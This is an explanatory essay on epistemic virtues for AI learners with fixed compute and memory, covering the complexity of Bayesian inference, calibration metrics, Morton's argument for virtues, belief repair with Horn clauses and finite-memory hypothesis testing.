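# Epistemic virtues for AI systems with fixed compute and memory

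## Budgets, beliefs and the three virtues in question

A computer program that learns from data runs on a machine with finite speed and memory, so it cannot consider every hypothesis, check every belief or keep every fact. Its epistemic virtues, in a definition that comes from the philosopher Adam Morton, are the lasting traits that help it reach true or useful beliefs despite these limits, and that it could not replace by reasoning its way to the same result. Three candidates are calibration, open-mindedness and reliable inference. Work on them comes from computer science, statistics, economics and philosophy.

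A *learner* is any system that turns observations into predictions or actions, such as a spam filter, a weather model or a chatbot. A learner's *budget* is the fixed amount of computation or storage it may use. A computation budget caps the number of elementary steps it can take before it has to answer. A memory budget caps the number of bits it can carry from one moment to the next. A learner with b bits of memory has only 2^b possible internal states, whatever it has seen.

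The number of examples a learner sees is also a limit, but on its evidence rather than its budget. A medical program with fifty patient records and a month of computing time may learn little because the records contain little information. With fifty million records but only one second per diagnosis, it may miss a pattern in its own files. When a learner produces its own examples by simulation, its budget also limits its evidence, because every simulated case takes computing steps.

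### The ideal Bayesian and its price

The usual standard is the *ideal Bayesian*, an imagined reasoner with unlimited resources that assigns a probability to every hypothesis and updates all of these probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. To update, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gives to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

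Suppose a factory machine is either sound, with 10% of its parts defective, or worn, with 40% defective. The reasoner starts by giving "worn" a probability of 20%. The first part is defective. Multiplying each hypothesis's probability by its defect rate gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "worn" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "sound", so each now has a probability of 50%. A second defective part gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for "worn" and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "sound", so the probability of "worn" rises to 80%.

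Assigning probabilities to two hypotheses takes almost no compute or memory. But a full probabilistic description of n yes-or-no variables, such as whether a patient has a fever or a test came back positive, needs a probability for every combination of answers, or 2^n in total. That is about a billion for thirty variables and about 2 × 10^90 for three hundred, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out.

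Many real problems have a structure that makes such a table unnecessary. In a *belief network*, or Bayesian network, each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents, so the network needs only a small table for each variable. If none of the thirty variables has more than three parents, at most 30 × 2^3 = 240 numbers replace the billion. According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, in many interesting cases the size of the description grows linearly with n instead of exponentially.

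That solves the storage problem, but not the computation problem. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing an exact probability in a general belief network is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. ("Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) The problem is this hard because a belief network can encode a logical formula, as Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013). Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin flip, and the network's last node computes whether the formula is true. The formula has a solution exactly when that node has a nonzero probability of being true. A fast way to compute that probability would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any formula has a solution, which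 is itself an NP-hard problem.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probability is also NP-hard in general, for any margin of error below 0.5. (At 0.5 the task is trivial, since one can always answer 0.5.) Given such approximations, one could solve the formula using the same network. With "the formula is true" as the evidence, one would first estimate the probability that the first variable is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability must be above zero, so some solution has that variable true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability must be below one, so some solution has it false. One can then fix the variable at that value and repeat the process with the next. If the formula has a solution, this finds one after n estimates.

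These results depend on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. Whether that is true is the P versus NP question, which was still open when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) appeared at the end of November. Exact inference is also closely tied to counting solutions, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a weblog post on the proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, notes that nobody knows whether counting problems have fast methods either. "NP-hard" also does not mean "takes exponential time". The exponential-time hypothesis is the conjecture that solving logical formulas does take exponential time, and Computational Complexity reported that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false.

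The hard cases also have a recognisable cause, which is probabilities at or near 0 and 1. A network needs such probabilities to imitate a logical formula, because its nodes must behave like logic gates. When the probabilities stay away from those extremes, a randomised algorithm that Dagum and Luby published in 1997 gives good approximations in reasonable time. Dagum and Horvitz (2013), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, use a single number to measure how strongly a network's variables depend on one another. The running time of their sampling methods grows with the fourth power of this number, which typically falls as more evidence comes in. They conclude that worst-case hardness is sobering but no reason to stop looking for faster methods.

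Making good decisions can be computationally hard even for a learner that doesn't calculate probabilities. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision-maker who knows the process that generates a signal, sees the signal and picks an action. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no fast program always picks the best action, unless one action is best in every state of the world. Accepting nearly-best actions makes little difference if the guarantee must hold after every signal, because no fast program can then guarantee any improvement over ignoring the signal. It helps to tolerate failures on some signals and limit how many different signals can occur. A program can then, with high probability, get close to the best average payoff by simulating enough cases and counting the results.

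So the ideal is out of reach in general, but decent approximations are often available. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) answers the NP-hardness objection by showing that several approximate forms of Bayesian updating still do better than no model of uncertainty at all.

### Simon's bounded rationality

The economist Herbert Simon drew the practical conclusion in 1955, decades before these proofs. His idea, *bounded rationality*, is that a theory of rational choice has to start from what the chooser can compute and find out. Someone looking for an apartment cannot list every apartment in the city, score each one and estimate the chance of getting it. Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, which means setting a threshold for "good enough" and taking the first apartment that meets it. On a common reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia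 of Philosophy sets out, satisficing is the standard of rational action itself, not a fallback for people who fail to optimise. One objection is that choosing the right threshold may take as much work as optimising, and Simon's answer to this is less convincing than his answer to the apartment problem.

Checking beliefs for logical consistency can also require too much computation. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that just 140 independent beliefs allow 2^140 combinations of true and false, about 1.4 × 10^42, far too many to search for a contradiction. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper from 1987, Horvitz (2013) observes that the classical theory assumes sufficient computation, and that when delay is harmful a crude rule can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. Whether the ideal should still be the standard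 for limited thinkers is disputed.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Users can act on a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, applying this rule to it is still the best way to use it, even though a better forecaster might have given a different number.

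To test a learner, group its forecasts by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that came true. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here N is the number of forecasts, n_m the number in group m, acc(m) the share of them that came true and conf(m) their average stated confidence. Suppose a learner makes ten forecasts, five at 80% and five at 40%. If four in the first group and two in the second come true, both gaps are zero and so is the ECE. If the learner had instead put 95% on the first five, that group's gap would be 0.15 and the ECE would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

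A forecaster who knows only that six in ten such claims are true, and says 60% every time, also has an ECE of zero on these ten. The forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one claim from another. Making them takes only two counters, one for claims seen and one for claims that turned out true. A system can therefore stay calibrated after almost any cut in its compute or memory budget, which is a reason not to make calibration the only goal.

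*Log loss* catches the difference. It is a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what turned out true, and on average it is lowest when the stated probabilities are correct. With natural logarithms, the same ten outcomes give:

| Forecaster | First five claims (4 true) | Other five (2 true) | ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.673 |
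| Calibrated and informative | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.587 |
| Informative but overconfident | 95% | 40% | 0.075 | 0.657 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst ECE of the three but still beats the constant one on log loss, because its forecasts contain some information about the outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores language models on prediction-market questions, also finds that a low ECE need not go with a small forecasting loss. Accuracy need not track either measure. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a part of training when its log loss was getting worse.

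The ECE has its own defects. Forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort them into bins, and the ECE depends on the number of bins. Suppose a learner gives 49.9% to a claim that is always false and 50.1% to one that is always true. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin, where their errors cancel and the ECE is zero. With an even number, they fall in separate bins and the ECE is almost 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that when nearly all answers are right, a uniformly confident model can get a deceptively good score.

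Worse, the ECE can penalise honest forecasts. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine people whose true risks lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each person's true risk almost never repeats a number, so without bins each forecast is its own group and differs from the outcome (0 or 1) by at least a third. A forecaster who says 50% for everybody gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Hartline, Hu and Wu construct a replacement that honest reporting does minimise, but the ECE remains a standard baseline.

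### Open-mindedness and reliable inference

*Open-mindedness* consists of two separable traits: never ruling out a hypothesis for good, and staying able to revise beliefs when new evidence comes. The factory machine example illustrates both. If the reasoner had started with a probability of zero for "worn", no run of defective parts could have raised it, because zero times anything is zero. The test for the first trait is therefore whether, for each hypothesis, some stream of evidence could make it plausible again. Log loss gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens.

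If the reasoner starts at 20% again and sees fifty flawless parts in a row, each one multiplies the odds of "worn" by two thirds, and the probability drops to about 4 in 10 billion. That is still above zero, but if the machine then wears out, it takes sixteen defective parts in a row before "worn" becomes the more likely explanation. This delay, the number of observations it takes for beliefs to catch up with a change in the world, is the test for revisability. Limited memory links the two traits. A program that truncates probabilities to eight decimal places will have set "worn" to exactly zero before the fiftieth part, and no later evidence can raise it.

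*Reliable inference* means drawing conclusions by a method that is usually right on the kind of problem the learner meets. We test it by choosing a source of problems, a tolerance for error and an acceptable rate of failure, then counting how often the answers fall within the tolerance. Computer scientists call a method that passes "probably approximately correct". The result depends heavily on the source of problems. Cooper's theorem and those of Dagum and Luby concern the worst possible network, and a method that fails on it may do very well on the networks of an actual hospital, though it may also fail without warning when the hospital changes.

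All of this uses the same fixed budget of memory and compute. Memory that holds an unlikely hypothesis could instead store the likely ones more precisely, and compute used to check an answer could instead be used to find a better one. Anyone building a learner with fixed resources therefore needs to know which of these virtues still apply when the budget is cut, which change form, and which compete for the same resource.

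## Adam Morton's argument that every limited thinker needs epistemic virtues

Morton (2003), in *Epistemic virtues, metavirtues, and computational complexity*, argues that thinkers short of time or memory often fail when they try to work out the best way to use what they have, because working it out uses up the same time and memory. He calls this the *metaresource catch*. In one of his examples, a child learns to add 37, 19, 13 and 11 in their head by looking ahead for easy combinations. The child adds 37 and 13 to get 50, then adds 19 to get 69 and 11 to get 80. Years later the same person notices that this trick often produces wrong answers, and that adding the numbers in order is more accurate and at least as fast.

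Morton concludes that every limited thinker, human or machine, needs epistemic virtues because reasoning alone cannot manage its limits. He supports this with computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

### Six conditions for a virtue

On Morton's working definition, a trait is an epistemic virtue if it meets six conditions:

1. *Helpfulness*: in some circumstances it makes the thinker more likely to reach a goal such as a true, useful or explanatory belief.
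2. *Versatility*: these circumstances are varied, and so are the beliefs involved.
3. *Specificity*: in other circumstances it does not help.
4. *Non-knowledge*: it does not consist in having particular pieces of information.
5. *Non-redundancy*: the thinker could not get the same result through correct inference within its own abilities.
6. *Counterfactual sensitivity*: if the circumstances had been unsuitable, the trait would have been less likely to come into play.

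A good memory does not count as an epistemic virtue because it always helps, and knowing many Arabic words does not count because it is information. Someone who leaps to the same kind of conclusion whatever the evidence is sometimes right, but only by luck, so that habit is not a virtue either.

Morton's argument depends mainly on non-redundancy, the requirement that a virtue do something that following a rule could not. He contrasts the management of limits with courage, which people need because they feel fear. A fearless person could in principle replace courage with a rule about when to stand up to a bully. If a limited thinker could likewise infer and follow the best rule for using its time, it would need no virtue for that. So such a virtue cannot consist in doing something as much as possible, or in never doing it, since anyone could follow that instruction. It has to be a sense of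 how much is right in the circumstances. For example, a thinker can be too tolerant or not tolerant enough of daring hypotheses.

This test is hard for a machine to pass. A program that never sets a probability to zero is following a rule, and a forecaster that stays calibrated by counting how many past claims were true is doing arithmetic, so neither has a virtue in Morton's sense. Judging how much computation to give an unlikely hypothesis might be such a virtue.

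### Acquisition, checking and repair

Morton divides the upkeep of beliefs into three processes. *Acquisition* means gaining beliefs through perception, testimony and quick inference. For example, someone who hears that Saturn is not the only planet with rings concludes at once that some other planet has them. Acquisition has to take little effort, because a hiker who sees a bear must immediately connect it with what she knows about bears. *Checking* means searching for contradictions and other tensions among beliefs. *Repair* means adding and removing beliefs to resolve these problems, and deciding which problems can wait.

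On this account, checking beliefs takes more work than acquiring them because there is so much to search. Anyone can verify a written proof line by line, but showing that a set of beliefs is consistent requires finding a possible situation in which all of them are true. A set of 140 independent beliefs already has too many candidate situations to search. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagines a computer that examines each situation in the time light takes to cross a proton, and calculates that it could not have finished even if it had started at the Big Bang. A process that acquires beliefs quickly can therefore include only a few easy consistency checks, and contradictions will build up.

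A thinker can acquire beliefs slowly and check each one thoroughly, check quickly and miss things, or acquire beliefs faster than it checks them and resolve contradictions once it can no longer ignore them. Slow, thorough checking suits someone working on a mathematical proof but not someone facing a bear. To set the balance by a rule, the thinker would have to know how long checking will take and which beliefs it is about to acquire, and it cannot easily estimate either. Morton concludes that it needs virtues instead, and describes two families of them, which he names after the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Christopher Cherniak.

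*H-virtues* help a thinker decide whether to accept a conclusion or give up a premise. Someone who believes p and "if p then q" has beliefs that imply q. But Harman (2011) points out in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that it does not follow that they should believe q. If they already believe that q is false, the right response may be to drop one of the other two beliefs. Conservatism and doggedness affect this choice.

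*C-virtues*, such as caution and foresight, help a thinker decide which consequences of its beliefs to work out, since any set of beliefs has infinitely many and most are useless. Harman advises against cluttering the mind with useless consequences, but *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) disputes this principle. Harman also thinks that it is not normally rational to spend much effort checking one's beliefs for consistency, and not always sensible to stop everything else to deal with a contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some epistemologists go further and do not require complete consistency, because a complete check is impossible.

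### The "no short cuts" results

Morton argues that a thinker can't count on working out a reasonable compromise once, with approximations where necessary, and then applying it everywhere. He supports this with two mathematical results, which he states without proofs.

One result concerns choosing a method when all algorithms are classed as easy or hard. It rests on the assumptions that running one easy algorithm after another is still easy, and that every instance of a hard problem is also an instance of some easy one. (The second is less odd than it sounds, since for any single question there is a trivial program that just prints the right answer.) Under these assumptions, there is no easy way to trace the boundary between the hard and easy instances in an endless list of problem instances. Morton takes this to mean that there is always a short cut, but no short cut to finding short cuts.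 Roughly, if there were an easy way to pick the right easy method for every instance, picking the method and then running it would be an easy way to solve the whole hard problem.

The other result concerns predicting how long an algorithm will take. Some algorithms work by trying a series of easier algorithms until one gives an answer, as one might open a combination lock by trying every combination. Morton calls these algorithms *decomposable*. He says that, given decomposability and some less serious assumptions, no procedure can give useful bounds on the running time of every such algorithm. He compares this to the halting problem: no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. But he also restates the result as the claim that no general method of prediction can be easier than the algorithms in the series. This claim is weaker, because it allows a method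 that is just as easy. He suspects that decomposability is common but leaves the question to mathematicians.

Both results are about procedures that have to work every time on an unlimited range of problems. Morton notes that for a finite range, looking up the answer in a table is always an easy method. A machine that only handles problems up to some fixed size has a finite range, so strictly speaking the result about choosing a method does not apply to it. But in practice the table would be far too big to store, since problems described in 300 bits would need 2^300 entries. So for a machine with fixed memory, the argument depends on the size of that memory as well as on the theorems.

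A thinker that cannot work out the right balance on the spot has to prepare beforehand. Over months or years it can practise on many problems, keep the methods that work and learn which new problems resemble old ones. Morton calls the ability to carry virtues over to new fields a *metavirtue*. A machine-learning system is in a similar position when its designers use far more computation to train it than it can use on any one question.

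### Is inference really cheaper than checking?

Morton's comparison between deduction and consistency has a gap. Verifying a written proof is easy, but a thinker acquiring beliefs has to find conclusions. Deciding whether a conclusion follows is as hard as checking for contradictions, because q follows from a set of beliefs exactly when adding "not q" to them produces a contradiction. Morton concedes this in passing when he groups "A is deducible from B" with inconsistency rather than with checking a deduction.

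Morton can answer that acquiring beliefs only needs quick inferences, which may miss most of what follows from the thinker's existing beliefs. Whatever they do find still follows from those beliefs. A quick check for contradictions is less useful, because finding none does not show that there are none. So the asymmetry is in how useful an incomplete search is, not in how hard a complete one is.

However, complete checking can also take little computation if a thinker restricts its inferences. A *Horn clause* is either a rule such as "if a, b and c are true, then d is true", with any number of conditions or none, or a ban such as "a, b and c are not all true". *On the Complexity of Quadratization for Polynomial Differential Equations* (2020) gives a simple procedure for checking a set of them. The procedure starts with every statement false, and whenever all the conditions of a rule are true,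 it makes the conclusion true. If this ever breaks a ban, the set is inconsistent. If nothing more changes and no ban is broken, the set is consistent. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the problem, a result that *Hardness Results for Approximate Pure Horn CNF Formulae Minimization* (2012) credits to Dowling and Gallier. The same procedure draws the conclusions and checks for contradictions, so the gap between acquisition and checking disappears. But Horn clauses are less expressive, and cannot state, for example, that either the butler or the gardener did it.

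Repairing an inconsistent set of beliefs is still computationally hard when the beliefs are all Horn clauses. Suppose a detective has statements from hundreds of witnesses and a list of pairs who contradict each other. Each contradiction is a Horn clause ("these two are not both truthful"), and so is each presumption that a witness is truthful. The detective can quickly see that the witnesses cannot all be truthful, but finding the largest group who could be is NP-hard. Marques-Silva, Ignatiev and Morgado (2017) translate this problem and several others into Horn clauses in *Horn Maximum Satisfiability*.

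The detective could settle for dropping witnesses until the rest agree and none of those dropped could be added back without a contradiction. This is fast for Horn clauses. But if one witness contradicts ten others who agree with each other, the method may keep the one and drop the ten. Someone still needs H-virtues to judge which of the possible repairs are good.

Repairing Horn clauses is as hard as checking beliefs in full logic. Marques-Silva and colleagues rewrite any logical formula as a Horn repair problem, using a technique also found in *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017). They split each variable x into two statements, "x is true" and "x is false", and add a rule that the two cannot both hold. Each clause of the formula becomes a rule that its parts cannot all be false. A formula with N variables then has a solution exactly when a repair can keep N of the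 statements.

Revising beliefs to fit new information that contradicts them is harder still. Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri, in *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*, report that under every revision method Eiter and Gottlob studied in 1992, working out what follows from the revised beliefs is even harder than NP-complete problems. Some methods become fast when the beliefs are Horn clauses and the new information is small, but the revised beliefs may no longer be Horn clauses, so the next revision may be slow. To avoid this, Gogic and colleagues store two Horn approximations of the beliefs, one too weak and one too strong, and update both. The update is fast when the new information is a single Horn clause, but the approximations are not guaranteed to stay close to the original beliefs.

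Even deciding what to forget can be hard. A learner that wants to free up memory might ask whether it can delete an old revision without changing its current beliefs. According to *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025), this is easy to determine for a sequence of two Horn revisions, but for sequences of arbitrary length it is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Morton's argument therefore still applies when beliefs are limited to Horn clauses, but it has to depend on the difficulty of repairing beliefs rather than of checking them.

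### Hard in the worst case, manageable in practice

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, objects that most real beliefs, like the variables in a belief network, depend directly on only a few others. For example, beliefs about the corner shop bear on beliefs about East Asian politics only through whether the newspaper it sells is genuine, so someone can usually revise one set of beliefs without revising the other.

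SAT solvers, programs that look for solutions to logical formulas, also benefit from structure. When a modern solver runs into a contradiction, it records the cause as a new clause so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. It therefore doesn't have to go through every candidate, as Cherniak's imaginary computer does. Such solvers handle many practical problems with very large numbers of variables. Repair has also become more practical. In 2017, Marques-Silva and colleagues reported very significant improvements in programs that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

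Morton has a good reply. A thinker who knows that a solver usually succeeds still doesn't know whether it will succeed this time, or how long to wait before giving up. Morton suspects that it is rarely trivial to tell the difficult cases from the easy ones, though he knows of no general theorem that shows this. A solver also relies on rules of thumb about what to try next, which its developers have tuned on many earlier problems. A well-tuned sense of what to try next is close to what Morton means by a virtue.

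But this reply implies that whether a limited thinker needs virtues depends partly on the problems it meets, so complexity theory alone cannot prove that it does. Suppose "run the solver for a minute, then stop" works nearly as well as any other method on the problems a machine actually meets. Its designers can then write down that rule, and by the non-redundancy condition the machine needs no virtue for the task.

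Millgram also doubts that "it was too hard" makes a mistake rational. Every mistake has some computational explanation, so by that standard a student who fails a mathematics exam because of hunger and panic would have reasoned well. An engineer may be rational to build a device that takes shortcuts, but the device's errors are still errors. Morton can accept this, because he denies only that a limited thinker can find the best way of thinking by reasoning.

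### When ignoring a doubt is a virtue

Some useful traits are tendencies not to think about certain things. Rancourt (2024) notes in *The virtue of ignorance* that evidence almost never rules out every way of being wrong. People can still settle questions because most doubts never occur to them and they dismiss others without argument. In one of Rancourt's examples, Alya reads on a website that there is a jazz festival in the park. She wonders whether the date is wrong or the festival has been cancelled, finds photos of it posted that day, and concludes that it is on. It never occurs to her that someone might have hacked the website.

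People can't choose which doubts to leave unconsidered, because choosing would require thinking of them. Rancourt therefore assesses the neglect of doubts as a trait of the whole thinker, and credits Morton's 2012 book *Bounded Thinking* with the idea that this neglect can be a virtue. It saves time. It can also improve accuracy, because someone who considers a one-in-a-quadrillion possibility will probably give it too much weight.

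Part of this argument does not apply to a learner that works with probabilities. Rancourt wants to explain how people reach *full belief*, which leaves no room for doubt, whereas a program can act on a probability of 99% without ever settling the question. But considering each possibility still takes computation, so the program has the same practical reason to ignore most of them.

Neglecting a possibility becomes a vice when that possibility is likely or harmful enough to justify the effort of dealing with it. Car crashes are rare, but they can do serious harm and wearing a seat belt takes little effort. Slips are common in long calculations by hand, so it is good to make a habit of doubting the first answer. Rancourt also warns that ignoring a risk that turns out to be harmless can become a habit, which may eventually lead to disaster.

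Open-mindedness also limits how a program can ignore hypotheses. The program can safely leave a hypothesis out of a current calculation if it does not record the probability as zero and if something, such as a run of failed predictions, can make it consider the hypothesis again.

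## A learner with a handful of memory states

Keeping a neglected hypothesis available takes memory, and some learners have almost none. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated how well such a learner can decide between two hypotheses from unlimited evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and the favoured side comes up two times in three. After each toss, the learner guesses which side the coin favours, but it never finds out whether its guesses are right.

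Between coin tosses, the learner stores only which of M memory states it is in. A fixed rule, which may involve chance, determines the next state from the current state and the latest toss. Another fixed rule assigns a guess to each state. The learner's error is the long-run share of its guesses that are wrong. An ideal Bayesian's error goes to zero, and it only has to track the number of heads minus the number of tails. But this difference can grow without limit, so no finite set of states can hold it.

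### Two states, three states and rare moves

With two states, the best rule is to guess whichever side came up last. To find the error, suppose the coin favours heads. In the long run the learner must enter the "heads" state as often as it leaves it. It leaves after a tail, which has probability 1/3, and enters from the "tails" state after a head, which has probability 2/3. If h and t are the shares of time it spends in the two states, then

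h × 1/3 = t × 2/3

So h is twice t, and the learner guesses wrong a third of the time, whether it has seen one toss or a million.

A third state helps if the learner uses it well. Put the states in a row, with "unsure" between "heads" and "tails". From the middle, every toss moves the learner one step towards the side that came up. At either end, a toss for the other side moves it back to the middle only with a small probability δ, and otherwise it stays put. If the coin favours heads and u is the share of time in the middle, the flows between neighbouring states balance when

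h × δ/3 = u × 2/3 and u × 1/3 = t × 2δ/3

So h is four times t, whatever the value of δ. A smaller δ means less time in the middle, where the learner has no idea which side is right, and the error approaches 1/5. The price is that a learner at the wrong end takes longer to get to the right one:

| δ | Long-run error | Average tosses from the wrong end to the right end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 4 |
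| 0.1 | 21.2% | 24 |
| 0.01 | 20.1% | 227 |
| 0 | 33.3% | never gets there |

When δ is zero, the learner never leaves the first end it reaches, so only the first toss matters. δ therefore has no best value, because smaller positive values are always better but zero is the worst of all. Hellman and Cover showed that, in general, no rule is optimal. The rules that come close to the limit involve chance.

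Let I be the number of times likelier a signal is when it points to the truth than when it points away from it, which is 2 for this coin. Each extra state in the row multiplies the ratio of time at the right end to time at the wrong end by I. The lowest error that M states can approach is

error = 1 / (1 + I^(M−1))

This gives an error of 1/3 with two states, 1/5 with three and 1/17 with five. With 21 states, which fit into five bits, the error drops below one in a million, but no finite memory brings it to zero.

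If one hypothesis starts out much more likely than the other, a small memory can be useless. Hellman and Cover's formula for unequal starting probabilities applies only if the odds are at most I^(2(M−1)) to one, which is 16 to one for three states and this coin. If the odds are 20 to one in favour of heads, no three-state memory can hold enough evidence to overturn them, so the learner should always guess heads. A fourth state raises the limit to 64 to one, and learning can then reduce the error from 4.8% to 3.8%.

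The learner also needs randomness to make the rare moves. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any memory size there are problems on which every deterministic rule does hardly better than a coin flip, while a randomized two-state rule is almost always right. According to Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, a deterministic rule cannot make a move rarer than the rarest signal. The learner can extract random bits from the tosses, but then it has to store them. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory is.

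### Why not just keep the latest evidence?

A more obvious way to use a small memory is to store the last few signals and reason about them as a Bayesian would. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) compares this with the row of states. For a coin whose favoured side comes up 60% of the time, I is 1.5. With 64 states, a learner can store only six tosses, because each possible sequence needs its own state.

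| Memory states | Error with a row of states | Error with the last tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 35.2% |
| 64 | 8 in a trillion | 31.7% |

Irrelevant detail makes the stored sequence even less useful. In Leung's example, each signal also carries a random label unrelated to the truth. If the number of possible labels grows as fast as the square root of the memory, the learner can never store more than one signal, and its error stays at 40% however much memory it gets. If the number of labels grows as fast as the memory itself, the learner cannot store even one signal and does no better than chance. The row of states is unaffected because its rule doesn't use the labels. Even with four kinds of signal, each doubling of the memory eventually reduces the error of the stored sequence by only about 1%.

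Berg and colleagues compare several rules that don't use chance. If the learner stores sequences, its error shrinks as a power of the number of states. If it counts the heads in a block of tosses, the error shrinks faster, exponentially in the square root of the number of states. If it waits for a long run of heads or of tails and goes by whichever comes first, the error shrinks exponentially in the number of states itself. Such runs are rare but telling, and a learner with endless evidence can wait for them.

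### Good rules that look like biases

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies a variant of the problem in which the process ends with a small probability after each signal, and the learner then has to act on its current guess. When this probability is close to zero, the best rule again arranges the states in a row. The learner moves one step per signal in the middle of the row and hardly ever leaves the ends.

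Over a short stretch, a three-state learner looks biased. If it starts in the middle and sees a head, it moves to the "heads" end and then disregards almost every tail that follows. Psychologists would call this confirmation bias, or say that first impressions count too much. The learner disregards those tails even though, with the coin that is right two times in three, a learner at the "heads" end is right only 80% of the time in the long run. Over long stretches the bias reverses, because the starting position stops mattering and the most recent signals get too much weight.

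The same evidence can also make two learners disagree more. Suppose both have four states in a row, from "surely tails" to "surely heads", and see a tail followed by two heads. One starts in the state that leans towards tails. The first toss moves it to "surely tails", where it will probably ignore both heads. The other starts in the state that leans towards heads, moves one step towards tails and then two towards heads, and finishes at "surely heads". Both are now more convinced of what they already thought. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and most of them became surer of their original view.

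Calibration also depends on when one checks it. Suppose the three-state learner reports 80% confidence whenever it is in either end state. In the long run, that is exactly right. But after the first toss a Bayesian would be 67% confident, so the learner is overconfident. After a thousand tosses a Bayesian would be almost certain, so the learner is underconfident at 80%. Wilson finds the same pattern in general, with beliefs that are too extreme after a little evidence and too cautious after a lot.

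The published version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), covers problems with many kinds of signal. According to Hu's summary in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers* (2022), the learner in these problems should respond only to the strongest signal in each direction. Hu points out that this result assumes the decision is very far off. If the decision may come sooner and one signal nearly settles the question, the best rule can be to jump to the memory state at one end as soon as that signal appears and stay there. Hu calls this *information stubbornness*. The learner may then give the wrong answer forever, even with unlimited evidence against it.

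### More truths than the memory can follow

With more than two possible truths, a learner also has to settle which of them to follow. Leung considers N possible truths and M memory states, and calls the world small if N/M is small and big otherwise. The measure of failure is the *loss*, the shortfall from an ideal Bayesian's long-run payoff. If every right guess is worth 1 and every wrong guess 0, the loss is simply the share of wrong guesses. Leung proves that for any given problem there are constants K and r, with r below 1, such that the lowest achievable loss is less than

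K × r^⌊(M−1)/N⌋

The brackets mean "round down", so the exponent is roughly the number of memory states per truth. With 31 states, the exponent is 10 when there are three truths but only 3 when there are ten.

The rule behind this bound arranges the states as a star, with one central state and a branch for each truth. On the branch for truth 1, the learner always guesses 1. Signals for truth 1 move it outwards, and signals for other truths move it inwards with only a small probability. The further out it is, the more evidence it takes to bring it back to the centre and onto another branch. The designer needs to know how likely each signal is under each truth, but not how likely the truths are or what the right guesses are worth.

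A truth may not be the most likely cause of any signal. Suppose truth 1 produces signals a, b and c with probabilities 50%, 40% and 10%, truth 2 produces them with 40%, 20% and 40%, and truth 3 with 10%, 40% and 50%. No signal is most likely under truth 2, so a learner that always credits a signal to its most likely cause would never move towards truth 2. Leung's solution is to choose at random which truth to credit, with probabilities that depend on how likely each truth makes the signal, so b sometimes counts for truth 1, sometimes for truth 2 and sometimes for truth 3. On average, the truth that holds gets more credit than any other.

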